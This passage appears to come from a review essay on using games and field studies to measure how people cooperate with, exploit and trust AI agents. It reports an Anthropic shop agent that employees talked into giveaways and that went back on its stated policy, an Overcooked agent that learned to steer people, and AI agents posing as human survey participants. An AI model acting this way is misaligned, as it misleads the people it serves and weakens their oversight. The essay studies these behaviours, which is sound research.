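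This is difficult in a fast online game because a slow connection could make a human partner seem clumsier than an agent. When a central server runs the game, McDonald and Gonzalez explain, each player's key presses have to travel there and back, and the game has to wait for everyone's. An agent that runs in the participant's own browser avoids this delay. McDonald and Gonzalez's software lets two browsers exchange moves directly and corrects for the delay between them.

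### When a good score hides poor teamwork

A strong agent can earn a high score by doing most of the work alone, and researchers may then credit it with teamwork. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, counted useful handovers instead. Two actions form a handover if one player's action creates a condition that the other player's action needs:

$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

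Here $\text{add}(a_j)$ is what player $j$'s action makes true, such as "there is an onion on the counter", and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is what must be true before player $i$ can act. A handover is useful if the object ends up in a served soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

The researchers ran a study with 36 students, five of them in a pilot, and agents trained by four methods that all use varied practice partners. Either cook can make soup alone in Counter Circuit, but the two must work together to make it in Forced Coordination.

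| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful handovers | Human attempts ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Useful handovers | Human attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Scores and useful handovers were closely related in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but barely related in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The relationship in Forced Coordination is close partly because three onions and a plate have to cross the counter for every soup, which takes four handovers. At the usual 20 points per soup, that is one handover per 5 points, and the averages for all four agents match this ratio almost exactly. In Counter Circuit, pairs with the highest-scoring agent made only about one useful handover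 for every two soups.

The ignored attempts are harder to interpret. Biswas and colleagues count placing an onion on the counter as an attempt whether or not the person meant it for the agent. People sometimes put things down by mistake, as Hong and colleagues' recordings show, and some may prefer to work separately. In a preliminary test without people, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for useful handovers during training. The agents made more useful handovers and scored about as well as before, but it is still unclear whether human partners would notice or care.

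### Small stakes and very small samples

In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, taking advantage of a cooperative AI earned a person 30 extra points, worth 60 cents. A larger sum might tempt more people, or it might make them think harder about their choice. Researchers could test this by offering randomly chosen participants ten times as much for the same choice. Fixed fees can also distort results, because crowdworkers who receive them earn more per hour by rushing.

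Some studies are too small to support any comparison. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested how quickly people and language models adapt when their opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma switches strategy. Its ten human participants took 5.4 rounds on average to recover, compared with 3.7 for the model. The paper does not define its error margins. If these are standard errors, the 1.7-round difference is only about 1.4 times its own standard error and could easily be due to chance.

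The paper also contradicts itself. The abstract describes the models' adaptability as "rivaling or surpassing" that of humans, but the introduction lists as a contribution the finding that models adapt worse than humans. The text says people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the table gives 62% for people and 67% for the model.

The payoffs don't add up either. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, people supposedly cooperated in 78.5% of rounds and averaged 4.12 points. Cooperating earns at most 3 points in this game and defecting at most 5, so the highest possible average is:

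$$0.785 \times 3 + 0.215 \times 5 \approx 3.43$$

Unless the two figures cover different rounds, at least one of them is wrong.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group when everyone makes one decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups whose average rate of cooperation is $p$, a study needs about:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

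Detecting a difference of ten percentage points around a rate of 50% requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 people per group. Fewer people are needed if each plays many rounds, but the number doesn't fall in proportion to the rounds, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Harrell and Traeger's experiments and the bargaining study by Godazgar and colleagues each had more than 2,000 participants, so large enough samples are feasible.

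### Replacing people with models

Simulating players costs less than recruiting them. The Overcooked and Hanabi proxies imitate recorded players, and some researchers now ask a language model to play as a person would. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) tests this approach with the 11–20 game. Two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request suggests how many steps ahead a player is thinking. The researchers tried several models and ways of instructing them, but only a GPT-4o with additional training reproduced the spread of human choices.

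Newer models may not solve the problem. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), the gap in strategic games persists across generations of models and styles of prompt. The paper's explanation divides human play into two parts:

$$\text{human play} = \text{classical baseline} + \delta$$

The baseline is what standard game theory predicts, and δ is how people's behavior differs from that prediction. The paper proposes that language models compute only the baseline, so they can replace people in experiments only where δ is small. If so, they would be nearly useless for studying how people treat machines. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, the baseline is to defect against anyone, so any difference between how people treat humans and AI comes entirely from δ.

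This explanation is too simple, because ChatGPT always cooperated in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where the baseline is also to defect. Models evidently have their own δ, but that doesn't make them better substitutes for people, since there is little reason to expect it to match the human δ.

Simulated players can still reduce the number of people a study needs. Vaccaro and Curhan, who would combine many negotiations between agents with a smaller human sample, suggest using the human results to correct the agents' results statistically. In its simplest form, the correction is:

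$$\text{estimate} = M_{\text{all}} + (H - M_{\text{shared}})$$

Researchers can estimate people's average across all conditions as $M_{\text{all}} + (H - M_{\text{shared}})$, where $M_{\text{all}}$ is the models' average across all conditions, and $H$ and $M_{\text{shared}}$ are people's and the models' averages in the conditions both played. Suppose models cooperate 70% of the time overall, but in the shared conditions they cooperate 68% of the time and people 50%. The estimate for people is then 70 + (50 − 68) = 52%. The researchers have to choose the shared conditions at random, since the models may be further off in some conditions than in others. Carroll and colleagues made a simpler comparison by testing their agents with people as well as with a proxy for people.

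### AI agents that pose as participants

When researchers recruit people online, some of the participants may be AI agents. These participants add false answers to surveys, and in a study of how people play with AI, they can leave the study's agent playing with another agent instead of a person.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each complete an online survey 40 times. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, while the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one of the checks for AI, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers were the best way to tell the agents from the 3,242 human respondents. Timing was less useful, and the three local agents' response times were closer to those of humans than the commercial agents' were.

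Estimates of how common such agents are differ greatly. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon's MTurk, where they made up 11% to 16%, and even those looked more like old-fashioned bots. The lead author works for Prolific, which recruits research participants. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific's own detection test correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

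In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the share of participants who failed tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven online platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those failures may come from real people who are less attentive at home than under supervision. People also use AI for part of a task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants showed possible signs of AI use, which includes getting help from AI and handing it the whole task.

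Contamination can distort exactly the kind of result that alignment researchers care about. If a share $c$ of the participants are agents, the difference that researchers observe between two conditions is:

$$\text{observed gap} = (1-c) \times \text{human gap} + c \times \text{agents' gap}$$

In Karpus and colleagues' American trust game, the gap between how people treated humans and AI was 41 percentage points. If 20% of the participants in a repeat of that study were agents that treated both partners alike, the gap would fall to 33 points. If the share of such agents grew over several years, people would seem to be getting kinder to machines.

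The risk of AI contamination depends on the game. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as the highest risk, browser-based psychology tasks as an emerging risk, and supervised settings as safer. Fast games probably offer some protection for now, since models took much longer than people to finish The Mind when both played through the same screen.

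Response times alone are poor evidence of bots. One team suspected bots in its Prolific data because of unusual timing, and *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* disputed the inference. The team conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but also presented videos in which bots made by prompting alone complete three typical online experiments. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents in such experiments, should help researchers see which human responses agents can already reproduce.

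Bringing people into a laboratory, as Anwar and Georgalos did, largely avoids the problem. But laboratory studies usually draw on a narrower group of participants, often students, so the gain in internal validity comes with some loss of external validity.

### What has to carry over from a game

Even a flawless game experiment supports a conclusion about deployed AI only if further assumptions hold. The table lists four common inferences and the assumptions behind each.

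| Inference | Game result behind it | What must also hold outside the game |
|---|---|---|
| People will exploit compliant agents | Americans shared less often with a cooperative AI than with a cooperative human | People still take advantage when a business or another customer bears the cost |
| Users will trust agents too much or too little | People underestimated what generous bots would return | Users can see an agent's results and learn from them at a similar rate |
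| Agents may learn to steer people | An Overcooked agent blocked its partner's way to the onions | Training rewards the agent for outcomes that depend on how people behave |
| Private conventions are unsafe | People misread hints from self-play Hanabi agents | Agents develop such codes at work, and people can't find out what they mean |

The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because a Hanabi player isn't allowed to ask what a hint meant, while an office worker can ask a chatbot what it meant. But asking helps only if the chatbot's answer is accurate, which Hanabi experiments can't test.

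A game also has a known goal and a score, so it is easy to recognize that taking 100 points and leaving the partner with nothing is exploitation. When a customer talks an agent into a refund, it may be exploitation or good service, and the records may look the same either way. Games allow only a few actions. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two, so the experiment can measure how often people choose the selfish one but not what tactics they would invent if they could say anything. This also limits how an agent could steer people.

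People also have more authority over most deployed agents than a player has over a partner. A company that sees customers exploiting its agent can rewrite the instructions or switch it off, and an employee may have to approve what the agent does, but an Overcooked player has no such control over a teammate. Exploitation may therefore last longer in games than it would in deployment, and games may be poor evidence of whether people supervise agents carefully. The Diplomacy players who could accept or reject Cicero's advice were closer to being supervisors. Researchers could study supervision more directly with a game in which the person sees only part of the agent's work and must decide when to check the rest.

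Agents may also change before a study's results come out. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees program a robot dog, one with help from Claude Opus 4.1, and the team with Claude did much better. The model could not do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed them without human help about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The original experiment still shows how much the older model helped people, but with the newer model, these tasks may no longer require a person.

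### People who haggled with a shopkeeping agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lets us compare game results with behaviour in a real shop. For about a month, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned its 25% staff discount, since about 99% of its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would drop the codes, but was offering them again within days.

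In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as the shop's chief executive. Losing weeks became rare. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

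Employees moved on from haggling to other tricks. One almost got the agents to agree to a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than they were worth. When employees lost interest in this, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try both the old and new versions of the shop. The journalists talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

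Parts of this fit the game results well, since the helpful version of GPT-4 also got less cooperation than people did. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful. Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, describes a similar weakness in its own agents in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff.

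Without a control group, though, nobody knows whether employees treated the agent worse than they would have treated a human shopkeeper. They might also have haggled with a new colleague who kept handing out discount codes. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, because they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and the journalists had been invited to do the same.

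The improvement in the second phase is just as hard to explain. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions, added the chief executive, and kept making changes while its staff grew tired of asking for deals. In Harrell and Traeger's experiment, by contrast, the gap between how people treated an always-cooperative "bot" and "human" widened over ten rounds. People may first learn to exploit an agent and then get bored with it, and a ten-round game would be too short to show this. Or employees may have stopped asking because the improved agent refused more often.

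A controlled version would randomly connect customers to either the agent or a person, with both using the same chat account, stock and price limits. Varying what customers know about the shopkeeper would separate the information effect from the opponent effect. Another AI-run shop, Andon Market, has opened to the public in San Francisco. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent handles its hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants serve customers. Its customers are probably more typical than Anthropic's staff, but with only one shop there is no comparison group.

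### A real market with random assignment

A field study can have a control group. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 to spend and a Claude agent to buy and sell belongings for them. The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

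When both models were in the market, people with the stronger one completed about two more deals each. Across the four markets, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. The researchers had assigned the models at random, so they could attribute these differences to the models rather than to the people who had them.

The participants seemed not to notice. They rated the deals from the two models as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides). They also ranked the results of all four markets after seeing them. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's result and 11 the weaker one's, a split that chance could easily produce. These rankings reflected more than price, since each market also left people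 with different items. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that trust will follow performance. People in Jiang and colleagues' trust game saw exactly how many points came back, whereas a seller doesn't normally learn what another agent would have got for the same bicycle.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition, agents instructed to be more dominant won better terms, but the same effect did not appear in Project Deal. There, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on what people paid, or on what they received once the researchers accounted for these sellers' higher asking prices. The two studies used different models and goods, and Project Deal's participants chose their own instructions, so it isn't clear why the results differed. Participants in Project Deal also left all the bargaining to their agents, so the study can't show how people behave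 when they face an AI themselves.

### The case for games as testbeds

The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls for more work on games in which players can gain by cooperating. Games can be useful without resembling deployed AI because they let researchers cheaply change one thing at a time and see what it causes. Researchers can then check for the same mechanism in deployed AI. Project Vend, by contrast, had real customers and goods, but too many things changed at once to identify a cause.

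Vaccaro and Curhan make a related argument for using AI agents as partners in negotiation experiments. A person told to be "somewhat warm and somewhat dominant" has to guess what this means, gets tired and reacts to rudeness, whereas an agent can stay warm towards a hostile person and start the next negotiation unaffected by the last. They acknowledge that experimenters' control over an agent is imperfect. Raising its warmth setting from 60 to 70 may change its behaviour more or less than raising it from 70 to 80, and another model may respond differently to the same settings.

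Exploitation shows how the two stages could fit together. Harrell and Traeger's results suggest that people take more advantage of a "bot" when it never retaliates. If the same mechanism operates in a shop, customers should ask for fewer undeserved discounts when the agent keeps a record of who has misled it and refuses those customers next time. A company could test this by randomly assigning customers to an agent that keeps such a record or one that doesn't. The shop agent in Project Vend got software for tracking customers, but everyone dealt with the same agent, so the experiment couldn't isolate the software's effect.

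A weakness of this defence is that games are cheap enough to run that researchers have tried many of them, and the machine penalty appears in only some. Someone can cite the American trust game to predict that users will mistreat an agent, or the repeated prisoner's dilemma with chat to predict the opposite. For a fair test, researchers would have to say in advance which game resembles the situation they care about and what result outside the game would prove them wrong.

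How closely a game must resemble real use also depends on the claim. Hong and colleagues' agent learned to steer people by training on recordings in which nobody was trying to teach it to do so. This shows that such training can produce steering, which gives developers a reason to look for it in their own agents. The cooperation rates in these studies are much less likely to hold elsewhere, because they depend on the payoffs, the wording and the people. A company that wants to know how often its customers will take advantage of its agent therefore has to measure that itself.
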